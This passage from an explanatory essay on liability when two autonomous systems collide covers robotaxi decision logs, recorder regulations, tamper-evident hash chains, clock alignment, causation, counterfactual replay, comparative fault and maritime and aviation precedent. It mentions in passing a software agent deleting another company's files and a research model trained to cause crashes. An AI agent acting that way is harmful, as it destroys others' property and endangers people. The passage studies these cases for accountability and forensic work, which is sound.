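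Investigators can use the logged command to distinguish a software fault from a fault elsewhere in the car. If the software sent a brake command and car B kept rolling, the dispute is about the brakes.

The software version may be the most useful entry in the log, because a negligence claim depends on what people did or failed to do. A can use it to find the release date, the tests B ran before then, and the faults B's staff already knew about. The NHTSA filing on the Phoenix collision gives only "5th Generation ADS, Version 10" (ADS stands for automated driving system), which may cover many releases. The European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles are stricter and require a unit's version identification to change whenever an update alters what the unit does in ways relevant to the rules. If the system is learned, A also needs B to have kept the weights, since a version number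 is of little use without the network it refers to.

Remote human help could change the basis of the claim. Robotaxi companies employ staff who advise cars from a distance, and some of these staff can drive the cars. If one of them told car B to keep reversing and hadn't checked the camera, she was careless, and B's operator is liable to A for her carelessness under *respondeat superior*.

All of these layers record only what somebody thought to record. In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) imagine a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase that its owner later finds broken. The robot logs each press of its bumper, but a wall and a vase produce the same entry. An expert might notice that the robot usually hits a wall about every 30 seconds, or every 5 seconds in a turn, and so suspect a hit that came after 15 seconds.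 But the robot might instead have bumped a cat, which knocked over the vase. Logging the robot's position every five seconds might have settled the question. Kacianka and his colleagues therefore want log formats that engineers can extend after a product is in use, and they accept that "We do not know" will sometimes be the best answer.

### What companies have to keep

Most American cars already carry an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and throttle readings from just before a crash. Federal rules set its format but do not require carmakers to install one. The current standard is two readings a second for five seconds. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) keeps a planned increase to ten readings a second for 20 seconds but delays it, so that a quarter of each large manufacturer's vehicles must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031. At 62 mph, the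 speed of the Tesla in *Benavides*, a car travels about 14 m between readings under the current standard and less than 3 m under the new one.

Neither standard would have helped in Phoenix. A recorder has to save data only if an airbag or similar device fires, or if the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. No airbag went off, and a car that hits another of the same weight at 5 mph normally slows by less than that.

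California's rule suits driverless cars better. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, the state adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must certify that its cars store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision with a vehicle, person or object. A commercially available tool must be able to retrieve the data, and the company must keep them for three years. The rule sets no minimum severity, so a car-park bump would count. But the rule does not clearly cover predictions or scores, and it would not bind a company operating only in Arizona.

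California now also requires companies to report data that could reveal a pattern, including system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

The UN has developed a separate recorder for automated driving (DSSAD). Doherty (2021), one of the leaders of the group responsible, describes in the slides *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* a function that can help "establish the cause of any crash". The group's parent body agreed on a narrower purpose in 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an archive of vehicle rules. The main aims were to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. Courts could use the data to decide liability, but that was not the primary goal.

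UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already includes such a recorder, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the British government, explain that these recorders time-stamp events such as a handover between driver and system, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision. Those entries show who was driving, which A and B do not dispute. Chen and Hynd also suggest a detailed recording that starts when something goes wrong, which would be more useful to A because investigators could compare what the system did with what it should have done.

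UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The rules come in two forms, one of which is a Global Technical Regulation. The United States belongs to the agreement behind that regulation, but each country decides whether to adopt it into its own law, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the United States almost certainly will not. The draft Sidley describes requires data to be protected against manipulation and kept in standard formats, and it requires manufacturers to explain what the data mean.

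The other form, UN Regulation 185, falls under an agreement that the United States has not joined. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December. One proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Negotiators amended the recording requirements again before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

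Federal crash reports are a different kind of record, which companies write after the crash. NHTSA's standing order requires them for certain crashes, and the Phoenix collision qualified because a tow truck took a car away. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used these reports to compare Waymo with human drivers. It found that, per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police. B might quote a figure like that in its defence, but the study left out car parks.

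The researchers also found the reports hard to use. The 1,692 records they started with covered only 977 incidents. Nearly all the narratives had redactions, and some were entirely blacked out. Companies do not have to report mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. The reports do not distinguish remote staff who drive a car from those who only advise it.

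Each incident number identifies one company's reports about a crash, so if A and B both reported their collision, the two reports would carry different numbers and a researcher would have to match them by hand. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

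The EU's AI Act has a more general logging rule. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor the systems in use. It leaves the contents of the log largely open, except for remote biometric identification. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

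Company B will not have to keep a driving log under the Act after either date. Road vehicles are covered by separate EU vehicle legislation, and the Act only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 12 could still apply to AI that manages road traffic, such as a signal controller that sends A and B into the same junction. It would not normally apply to a software agent that deletes another company's files, unless the agent was doing a high-risk job such as screening job applicants.

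The EU's vehicle approval rules may produce better evidence of what people did. The documents describing a driverless system, including the manufacturer's confidential safety analysis, must remain available for ten years after production of the model ends. That analysis could show whether anyone considered the case of two robotaxis leaving neighbouring stalls.

### Whether a log can be trusted

An obvious objection to a decision log is that the defendant wrote it. Kacianka and his colleagues want the entries to be true and complete, and want nobody to be able to change them afterwards. Engineers can make changes detectable by chaining the entries together:

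hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

- rₙ is the nth entry in the log.
- H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Any change to the data gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one.
- hₙ is the fingerprint of the nth entry combined with the fingerprint before it.

If somebody alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, every fingerprint from the 500th onwards changes.

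This alone does not protect A, because B holds the whole log and could quickly recalculate all the later fingerprints after altering an entry. Someone else has to hold a fingerprint that B cannot take back. Car B could send its latest fingerprint to an insurer every minute and again on contact, and two cars that collide could also send each other theirs. If B then altered earlier entries, A could prove it, but A could not learn the contents of the log from the fingerprint.

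Chaining does not make an entry true, since a misread distance also gets a valid fingerprint. It also does not stop B from destroying the log, though A's copy of the fingerprint would be evidence that the log had existed. A group from the engineering body IEEE warned NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port after a crash to delete or copy its data, and asked for encrypted keys to prevent this.

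Someone also has to keep the log long enough for it to be used in a lawsuit. The AI Act's six-month retention period is much shorter than the time people have to sue. For property damage, Arizona allows two years, and England allows six for negligence claims. California's three-year retention rule matches the state's time limit for property damage claims.

Police custody of the car's computers made the difference in *Benavides*, but company A cannot expect police to seize a robotaxi after a minor collision. Its lawyers should write to company B on the day of the collision, demanding that B preserve its car's memory, and ask for a neutral expert to copy the data from both cars' computers. Companies whose fleets share streets could agree to these steps in advance, much as SpaceX agrees with other operators on which satellite will move.

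A also needs access to B's logs and a way to read them. Under American law, the data in an event recorder belong to the vehicle's owner, so A normally needs B's consent or a court order. The EU's new product liability rules also let courts order disclosure. A cannot interpret entries such as "class 7, state 3" without B's key to the codes, so it is worth including the UN requirement for an explanation from the manufacturer in any court order.

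### When the log is missing

American federal courts deal with lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It applies when a company loses data it should have kept because it expected a lawsuit, did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear how the data disappeared. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable, an instruction known as an adverse inference, only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them and was not merely negligent.

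A dispute over a dented car would probably go to a state court, because federal courts normally hear state-law cases only when more than $75,000 is at stake. Arizona's rule on lost electronic evidence closely follows the federal one, while some states allow the inference that lost logs were unfavorable to the company even when it was merely careless.

B will probably say that its cars routinely overwrite old data. That is a good defense only for data overwritten before B should have expected a claim, and a company should expect one as soon as its car has hit a competitor's and been towed away.

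Rule 37(e) covers data that a company lost, so it does not help A if car B never recorded its predictions. A might argue that failing to record them was careless, but that argument fails on causation because a better log would not have prevented the collision. English law helps claimants slightly more. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's employee had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had failed in its duty to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach deprives the claimant of evidence risks having the facts found against it. A judge could treat a robotaxi company that ignored a recording requirement the same way.

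An inference from missing data also covers only what that data would have shown. If B deleted car B's list of detected objects, a jury might infer that the car had detected car A and kept going. The jury would still not know whether B had skipped a test.

### Putting two logs on one clock

If both logs survive, an expert has to put them on the same timeline. The error in the distance between the cars is their closing speed multiplied by the difference between their clocks. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a 0.1-second difference misplaces one car by 2 m relative to the other, enough to make a car that braked in time look as if it braked late.

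In a car park the distance error is smaller, about 22 cm at 5 mph, but the logs can still show events in the wrong order. If car A set off half a second after car B came into its path, a clock error of one second would make car A appear to have moved first.

Satellite navigation signals can keep both clocks almost exactly right, but a car under a concrete roof may lose the signals. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million then drifts by about 0.07 seconds an hour, or 1.7 seconds a day. Software can also create a discrepancy, because one company may timestamp an entry when light reaches the camera and another when the network has finished listing objects, perhaps a tenth of a second later.

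The contact itself gives the two logs a common moment, provided that both cars felt it. If a car records its acceleration only ten times a second, however, this fixes the moment only to within 0.1 seconds. A better method uses the fact that each car was watching the other. Car B's wheel sensors recorded its speed, and car A's lidar recorded the same movement from outside. The expert slides one speed curve along the other until they fit, which means finding the time shift s that makes this sum as small as possible:

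Σ [v(t) − u(t + s)]²

Here v(t) is car B's speed in its own log at time t, and u is car B's speed in car A's log. The expert then repeats the calculation with car A's speed. Both calculations estimate the difference between the clocks, so the results should agree. If they do not, one system may be timestamping its measurements late, or somebody may have altered a log. The method needs changes of speed, because a constant speed matches equally well at any clock difference, but cars leaving parking stalls start and stop often.

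Car A's measurements also help meet the objection that the defendant writes the log. If B changes car B's recorded speed, the new figures still have to match what car A measured, a check that a pedestrian does not have. Car A's sensors cannot confirm what car B predicted, so to check the logged predictions A has to rely on outside fingerprints or rerun B's software on the same sensor data.

Conventional crash recorders make it harder to align two vehicles' recordings because UN Regulation 160 leaves the location, date and time of a crash out of the record. An expert can align two such recordings only by using the crash itself as the common reference point. Logs from driverless vehicles should hold more, but each company may measure positions from a different starting point and label objects differently, so the expert may have to convert the positions and labels to a common format before comparing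 the logs.

Events are easier to reconstruct when both systems are software agents. When company A's agent deletes files that company B's agent is writing, the shared storage service can record both actions on one clock, and neither company controls that record.

### What the logs would add in Phoenix

The public filing does not give the time between the second Waymo starting to reverse and the first one setting off. If it was three seconds, a careful human in the first car would have waited, but if it was a third of a second, probably nobody could have reacted. Logs from both cars, aligned in time, would show how long it was.

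The logs would also show what each car detected and predicted about the other. If car A never detected that car B was moving, that would weaken A's claim and support B's counterclaim. If each car detected the other but wrongly predicted that it would wait, the dispute would be about how the two companies tested their software. Car B's software may also have issued a command to stop, but the command came too late or the brakes were slow to respond. The filing is consistent with all three possibilities.

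Even two perfect logs would record outputs without the reasons for them, but A can rely instead on people's decisions, like those investigators found in the Uber case. A would look for earlier logs with the same misprediction and ask who at B had seen them. If there were none, the cause inside the network would matter more, and finding it would take methods that examine the model itself.

### Cost and privacy

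Carmakers and their suppliers told NHTSA that longer recordings need more memory, and larger capacitors to finish saving the data if a crash cuts the power. NHTSA estimates that its delay will save the industry $36 million to $90 million between 2027 and 2030. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so even the higher figure works out to less than $6 for each vehicle sold in a single year.

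A robotaxi already has the sensors and the computer, so the extra cost of logging is mostly storage. If it produces a gigabyte of data per second, a 30-second log takes up 30 GB. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping that log for three years costs about $22.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage logging more than its price does. Event recorders are voluntary, so a carmaker that finds the rules too burdensome can switch them off, and the industry's trade association told NHTSA that the original deadline might have led carmakers to do so. Operators whose fleets collide have a better reason to keep records, since each must prove its own claim.

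Privacy is a more serious problem. A robotaxi's cameras film passengers and passers-by who have not consented, and one commenter asked NHTSA for clear limits on who can see recorder data. A judge can restrict access to footage of the seconds around a crash to the lawyers and experts. But A's best evidence about car B's 6% forecast comes from thousands of encounters in which nothing happened, and keeping video of all of them would be hard to justify. B could keep the object lists instead, since an entry such as "car, 2 m to the right, stationary" identifies nobody and takes up very little space. The lists would omit any car the software failed to detect, which only the video would show.

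## Causation and dividing the blame between two systems

Even if both logs survive and show that each car had detected the other, Company A still has to prove that B's carelessness caused the collision. It is hard to attribute the collision to one side when both cars had to move for it to happen. In the last few seconds, car A could pull forward and to the left or wait, and car B could keep reversing or wait.

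| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | Collision | No contact |
| Car A waits | No contact | No contact |

The bottom left cell is an assumption. The NHTSA filing does not give the cars' exact positions, so car B might have backed into car A even if A had not moved. In that case, only B's move was a but-for cause.

If the table is right, each car's move was a but-for cause of the crash. A gains little by proving that the crash would not have happened if car B had waited, because B can prove the same about car A.

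Some collisions do have a single cause of this kind. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a car and a lorry meet at a yellow light. They collide if the car's driver brakes and miss each other if he continues, whatever the lorry driver does. Under the paper's definition, a driver is responsible if he could have guaranteed that there was no crash, so only the car's driver is responsible. In the car park, each car could have guaranteed this by waiting, so both are responsible.

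### Legal cause and the standard of care

A court asks what would have happened if company B had taken reasonable care, not if car B had stayed in its depot or happened to wait. If a careful company would have released the same software, A loses, because company B's carelessness did not cause the crash, even though car B helped to cause it.

Legal cause, or proximate cause, then excludes but-for causes that are too loosely related to the harm. If B had forgotten to renew car B's registration, the lapse would be a but-for cause of the collision, because a careful company would have kept the car off the road that day. But B would not be liable on that ground, because an unregistered car is no more likely to bump its neighbour. A skipped reversing test is different because the test is meant to prevent reversing collisions. B might argue that car A's departure broke the chain of causation between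 the skipped test and the dent, but that would probably fail, since any careful tester expects cars to leave neighbouring stalls.

The conduct of both companies can easily meet these tests, and then the standard of care has to decide who bears the loss. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, quotes the four outcomes for ship collisions that the English admiralty judge Lord Stowell set out in *The Woodrop-Sims* in 1815. If neither ship was to blame, as in a storm, each bore its own loss. If both were to blame, they shared the loss. If only the damaged ship was to blame, it recovered nothing. If only the other ship was to blame, the damaged ship recovered its full loss from that ship. Two moving ships are usually both but-for causes of their collision, so causation could not have distinguished these cases. The same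 four outcomes are possible for A and B.

### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay means running the recorded situation again with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Fleet statistics cannot replace it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) separates the general claim that texting at the wheel causes accidents, which is true with some probability, from the claim that it caused one particular driver's crash. Similarly, B's fleet data might show that skipping the test led to more bumps overall, but A also needs evidence that it led to this one. An expert could look for that evidence as follows.

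1. Copy both cars' logs and put them on one clock.
2. Rebuild the car park in a simulator, with the two cars where the logs place them.
3. Load the software release that each car was running, with its weights, maps and settings.
4. Run everything unchanged. If the simulated cars do not collide as the real ones did, find out why before going on.
5. Change one thing that careful conduct would have changed.
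6. Run the scene again, many times if the software's output varies, and count the collisions.

The two sides' experts are most likely to disagree at step 5. A argues that the skipped test would have led B to retrain car B, but the retrained software does not exist, so the expert needs a stand-in. The previous release or a formal safety rule may do. If B fixed the fault after the crash, the fixed release is closest to what a careful company would have had. However, American rules of evidence generally stop a claimant from using a later repair to prove carelessness. They allow it for some other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if B denies it, so A's lawyers would have to justify a replay using the fixed release before a jury saw it.

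A harder problem is that each car reacts to the other. Suppose the fixed release makes car B stop half a metre earlier. If the simulator moves car A along its recorded path, the cars miss by a few centimetres. But car A's software would have detected that car B had already stopped, and might have calculated that it had room to cut the corner more tightly. The cars would then touch anyway.

*AETHER* (2026), a test system for driving software, shows how large this effect can be. It ran four driving programs through the same scenes twice, first with the surrounding traffic on its recorded paths and then with traffic that could react. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the test car's fault fell by about 28 per 100 runs with reactive traffic. Of those collisions with recorded traffic, 98% were rear-end collisions, and the test car had braked hard just beforehand in only 6% of them.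 The recorded cars had kept to their paths and hit a test car that was not there when the scene was recorded. Collisions that were the test car's fault rose by only 4 per 100 runs, which could be chance.

So a replay on fixed paths can produce crashes that would not have happened and, as the car-park example shows, miss ones that would have. It may still answer a narrower question, whether a driver could have avoided the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) holds the other car to its path and replaces the driver of the car under examination with a simple braking rule. If the rule avoids the crash, the crash was preventable, which would give company A useful evidence about car B's driving. If it does not, the result would prove little, because a driver who braked differently or steered might still have avoided the crash. The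 method therefore gives a lower bound on how many crashes were preventable.

To test how the two cars react to each other, an expert needs both companies' software in one simulator. Neither company will want to hand its driving system to a rival, so a court would probably have to appoint a neutral expert and restrict who sees the results.

### Chance, accuracy and old software

Driving software may act differently in the same situation, because some systems choose partly at random and small differences in timing can change a result. Even if the software is predictable, the outcome on a snowy road is uncertain. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the example of two autonomous vehicles approaching a junction in snow to examine how to allocate responsibility when each vehicle's actions affect only the probability of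 an outcome.

A court needs to use those odds to decide what caused one crash. Suppose that the software car B was running collides in 90 of 100 replays, and the careful version collides in 60. The careful version avoids a collision in 40 replays. B's actual software avoids one in only 10, so it must collide in 30 to 40 of the replays that the careful version survives. Given that the real cars did collide, the chance that careful conduct would have prevented it is between 30/90 and 40/90, or 33% to 44%. Because this is below 50%, A loses on the balance of probabilities, even though A has shown that B's carelessness made a crash more likely.

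If the careful version collides in only 30 runs, the same reasoning gives at least 60/90, or 67%, and A wins on this point. In general the chance of prevention is at least

1 − q/p

where p is the share of replays that end in a collision with the actual software, and q is the share with the careful version. A is safe if the careful version crashes less than half as often.

Those percentages are no more reliable than the simulator. If the careful version of car B stops 20 cm short of car A, and the simulator can misplace a car by 30 cm, the replay can't establish whether the cars would have collided. Cameras create another difficulty, because once car B leaves its recorded path, the simulator has to construct images that the car's cameras never recorded. The unchanged run in step 4 checks some of this. A better check is to replay other encounters with known outcomes, including ones where the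 cars missed each other.

If B did not keep the software release that was running in July, a replay can only show how the car would behave with its current software. The problem is worse for software agents that use a model hosted by another company, because that company may withdraw the model altogether.

### What the research tools can handle

Researchers have built tools for parts of this work, but those that give the firmest answers handle the smallest systems. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called soid that lets an investigator pose questions about a driving program's behavior. Soid treats the log as a set of equations that record facts such as where the other car was and that its right indicator was on. It then combines every path the program's code could take from that situation into one logical formula, which a solver can prove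 true or false.

An investigator can ask what the car did, whether it might have done something else in some range of situations, and whether it would have done the same in all of them. The answer soid gives to the last question covers every situation in the range, while an ordinary replay samples them one at a time.

Their test used a crash at a junction in a toy simulator. A car without priority pulled out because the other car was signalling a right turn, but the other car went straight on. The researchers trained three versions of the decision model. They rewarded the "standard" version for speed but penalised it heavily for crashes. They rewarded the "impatient" version only for speed, and the "pathological" version mainly for causing crashes. All three pulled out, so the investigator could not tell them apart from the crash alone. When the investigator changed the turn signal, the standard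 car would sometimes have waited and the other two would not. When the other car's position could vary as well, the pathological car sometimes waited too, but the impatient one never did.

That is close to the evidence company A wants, because the three cars differed in what people had chosen to reward. The tool answered most questions in less than 20 seconds. Questions that let the position vary over a range took between two and five minutes, though the range covered only half a unit of distance in a very simple scene. The tool also depends on the program being deterministic and the log being true, and in 2023 it did not support deep neural networks, which robotaxis use. Judson and colleagues write that "while the human can lie, the car cannot", but the company that supplies the log could falsify it.

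In a second test, the researchers wrote a program that estimated a person's health risk with a decision tree. The tree was sound, but the surrounding code gave it pounds and inches instead of the kilograms and metres it expected. An expert who examined only the tree would have found nothing wrong. A should therefore also examine the ordinary code around car B's network, because the mistake may be there, and it would be much easier to explain to a jury than a mistake in the network.

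Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, worked with a full driving system, Apollo 7.0, which the Chinese company Baidu develops. Their tool searches the recording of a crash for the events that led to it. It cuts the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards the stretches that have nothing to do with the crash, which removed 62% of the frames while keeping 94% of the critical ones. It then looks for five kinds of causal event:

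- a wrong prediction of which road users matter
- a wrong prediction of another vehicle's path
- a bad driving decision, such as overtaking at a junction
- an unsafe speed or path
- loss of control, such as a skid

The tool found at least one such event in 103 of 110 simulated crashes (93.64%). The seven it missed were minor scratches, so it may be less useful to a claimant with minor damage. All 110 crashes took place in rain or snow, and loss of control appeared in all 103, so that label did little to distinguish one crash from another.

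The researchers then planted eight known faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. The tool identified the right cause in 96.44% of the crashes from prediction faults and 85.73% of those from planning faults. In most of the cases it missed, several related events had happened together. It took the longest-lasting event as the main cause, which is reasonable for an engineer fixing the software. The rule is less reliable for a lawyer, because how long an error lasts does not determine whether it was a but-for cause. Sun and colleagues tested the tool only in simulation, and warn that it may not work well when another vehicle hits the car from behind.

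Neither tool examines two learned systems reacting to each other. A newer paper, *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), removes one object at a time from a simulated scene and measures how the car's driving changes. The car runs PlanT 2.0, an open-source planning network that works from a list of objects. A's expert could try this by deleting car A from car B's list. If car B reverses exactly as before, car A's presence in its path did not affect its driving. With an end-to-end system, the expert would have to edit car A out of the camera images instead.

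*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) deals with groups of machines that send each other commands, such as warehouse robots. Every machine signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. After an accident, the paper's tool discards commands that never took effect, works out which of the rest made a difference, and replays the incident without them to check. It reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can find that a machine broke a rule but that the breach changed nothing.

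Audita also gives each party a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of things that would have to be changed or held fixed to avert the outcome. If two agents each send a command to delete the same file, and either command would have been enough, both commands would have to be removed to save the file, so each agent gets 1/2. A simple but-for test would have cleared them both. In the car-park table, stopping either car is enough, so A and B each get 1. Those two degrees add up to 2, and Du and Chen say that they are not shares of a loss.

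In tests on teams of language models solving school maths problems, Audita had about a third of the error of the usual method, in which a model reads the log and names a culprit. On a set of incidents modelled on real robot accidents, it correctly assigned no blame when nobody was at fault, while the model judges always blamed someone. An exact replay needs fixed weights and fixed random seeds, and the expert must run the replays one at a time because running them together can change the arithmetic slightly. If another company hosts the model, replay gives only statistical support.

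Audita suits one operator's warehouse much better than a street with rival fleets. It assumes that machines influence each other only through recorded messages, but cars A and B influenced each other by getting in each other's way. It can also find breaches only of duties written down in advance, and nobody has written down the duties of two robotaxis leaving neighbouring stalls.

### Comparative fault in figures

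Suppose a court finds that companies A and B were both careless and that both breaches caused the collision. Comparative fault divides the loss according to each party's share of the blame. Say repairs cost A $10,000 and B $30,000, and the court puts 60% of the fault on A and 40% on B. Under the pure form of the rule, A recovers 40% of its own loss, or $4,000, and owes B 60% of B's loss, or $18,000. A therefore pays B a net $14,000.

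Other rules give other answers from the same findings.

| Rule | A pays B | A's final cost | B's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $14,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 |
| No recovery for a party more than half to blame | $18,000 | $28,000 | $12,000 |
| Equal split of the total loss | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| No recovery for anyone at fault | Nothing | $10,000 | $30,000 |

Arizona uses the pure form, and Texas denies recovery to a party more than half to blame, so the same collision would cost A $4,000 more in Austin than in Phoenix. The last row shows the old common-law rule, which survives in a few states, including Virginia and Maryland.

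Under the pure rule, each ten points of fault moves $4,000. Under the Texas rule, a single point can move more than that, because A pays a net $10,000 if it is 50% to blame and $15,300 if it is 51% to blame. Replay can't support a distinction that fine. Courts usually weigh how careless each party was and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm, and replay helps only with the second. The 67%–33% split in *Benavides* was a jury's judgment, and the split between A and B will probably be similarly rough.

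### Ships

Maritime law has the longest history of dividing a loss when nobody can measure the blame. According to Carey, the Rôles d'Oléron, a sea code from about 1150, split the damage equally when a ship under sail struck one at anchor, provided the moving ship's crew swore they had not done it on purpose. The stated reason was that an owner might otherwise deliberately leave a decayed old ship in the way of a better one. The rule was easy to apply, but it made the owner of a blameless ship at anchor bear half the damage.

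In 1789, English courts still split damages equally between ships, even when one had been more careless than the other. The Collision Convention of 1910 replaced this rule with shares proportional to fault. If the court cannot establish the degrees of fault, or if they appear equal, each ship bears half. The United States never joined, and its courts kept the equal split until 1975, when the Supreme Court abandoned it in *United States v Reliable Transfer*. In that case the trial court had put 75% of the blame on a tanker that ran aground and 25% on the Coast Guard.

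The Convention's equal split would help company A only if A first proved that both sides were careless. Under the Convention, each ship bears its own loss if the cause of a collision remains in doubt. The Convention also abolished legal presumptions of fault. The Liability Convention for space is similar.

Crewless ships make this arrangement harder to apply. Carey describes the *Mayflower*, a research ship with no one aboard, which crossed the Atlantic in June 2022. Its software checks the international collision regulations, marks unsafe situations on a map and chooses what to do. Carey also reports the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer's view that apportioning fault among the companies behind such software would be slow and expensive, and almost impossible if a system had learned something its designer did not intend. She suggests that strict liability may be the logical solution, though a difficult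 one. It would help the owner of a damaged pier more than it would help two shipowners, who would still have to argue about their shares of the blame.

Soyer's objection also seems weaker for collisions than for some other accidents at sea. The regulations already determine which of two crossing ships must keep clear, so a court can often tell from the ships' tracks which one broke the rule, without examining the software. Courts would still have to trace the breach to a person, but they could divide the blame between the two ships much as they do now.

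### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a unit that tracks nearby aircraft and advises the crew when a collision is likely. The two units coordinate, advising one crew to climb and the other to descend.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), found that the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger too late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb, but they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advice to descend, and 36 seconds after that advice the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger on radar and tried eleven times to phone Zurich without getting through.

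Both descents were but-for causes of the collision, as with the two cars. But either car could have prevented its collision by waiting, whereas the safety of each crew's choice depended on what the other crew did. Climbing, for example, was safe only if the other aircraft descended. Under the yellow-light definition, neither crew would be responsible, although much had gone wrong and 71 people had died. As with the two satellites that climb into each other, a shared rule has to determine which way each aircraft moves, and departing from that rule is strong evidence of breach.

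BFU also found causes that predated the last minute before the accident. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. German law bars such a report from assigning liability, so the courts had to decide it.

Relatives of 30 of the victims sued Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of the TCAS units, in Barcelona in 2007, after an American court declined to hear the case. Spain's Supreme Court gave the final ruling in *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015). The court applied New Jersey law to Honeywell and Arizona law to ACSS, because each company had its main establishment in that state.

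The judges rejected the makers' argument that pilots and controllers had created the danger and that TCAS had merely failed to remove it. They reasoned that a product meant to prevent harm, such as an airbag, is defective if a flaw stops it from doing so. They found physical causation because clearer instructions, or a reversal of the advice once one crew had disobeyed it, would have prevented the collision. They found legal causation because TCAS existed to prevent exactly this harm. A company that sells a collision-avoidance module for robotaxis could face the same argument, even if its module steered neither car.

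The claim about the design still failed. TCAS could already reverse its advice mid-encounter, but only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in height, and two aircraft descending together might never be. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar explain in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that European analysts had reported the weakness and proposed a correction. But American regulators prescribed the design and did not approve an improved version until April 2009, so the makers could not lawfully have sold anything else in 2002.

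The correction under discussion at the time might not have saved the aircraft either. It could improve only about half of such encounters, because only one unit of each pair could start a reversal. An expert who replayed the crash with one corrected unit but ignored how the two units coordinated could easily have reached the wrong answer.

The makers did lose on their pilots' manual, which was not clear enough that crews must follow TCAS even against a controller's instructions. The judges inferred causation from common experience, reasoning that adequate warnings generally prevent the harm they warn about, or there would be no point in requiring them. Company A could ask a court to reason the same way about a skipped test, though the causal link is less direct because a test prevents nothing until somebody acts on the result. Company B could not easily use the makers' successful defence,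 because no regulator prescribes the code in a robotaxi.

The judges then accepted that Swiss air traffic control had also caused the accident. Under Arizona law each party pays only for its own share of the fault, even if others at fault are not in the lawsuit, so the court halved what ACSS owed. New Jersey law did not allow Honeywell that reduction because the families had not sued Swiss air traffic control in this case.

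Arizona's rule would also apply to a collision in Phoenix. If the 40% of the fault on B's side is split into 10% for B as operator and 30% for a separate developer, B owes A only $1,000 of the $4,000. A has to claim the other $3,000 from the developer and prove that the developer was careless too.

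## Interpretability findings as evidence

If a separate developer built car B's software, company A has to prove that the developer was careless, and much of the developer's work now consists of numbers inside a neural network. A decision log can show that car B's software estimated a 6% chance that car A would move off, but not what in the network produced that estimate. Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour, might show this.

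A court could use interpretability methods to find out whether car B's network had detected car A and why car B kept reversing. The court would also want to know whether the developer could have found the flaw before release.

### How an expert examines a network

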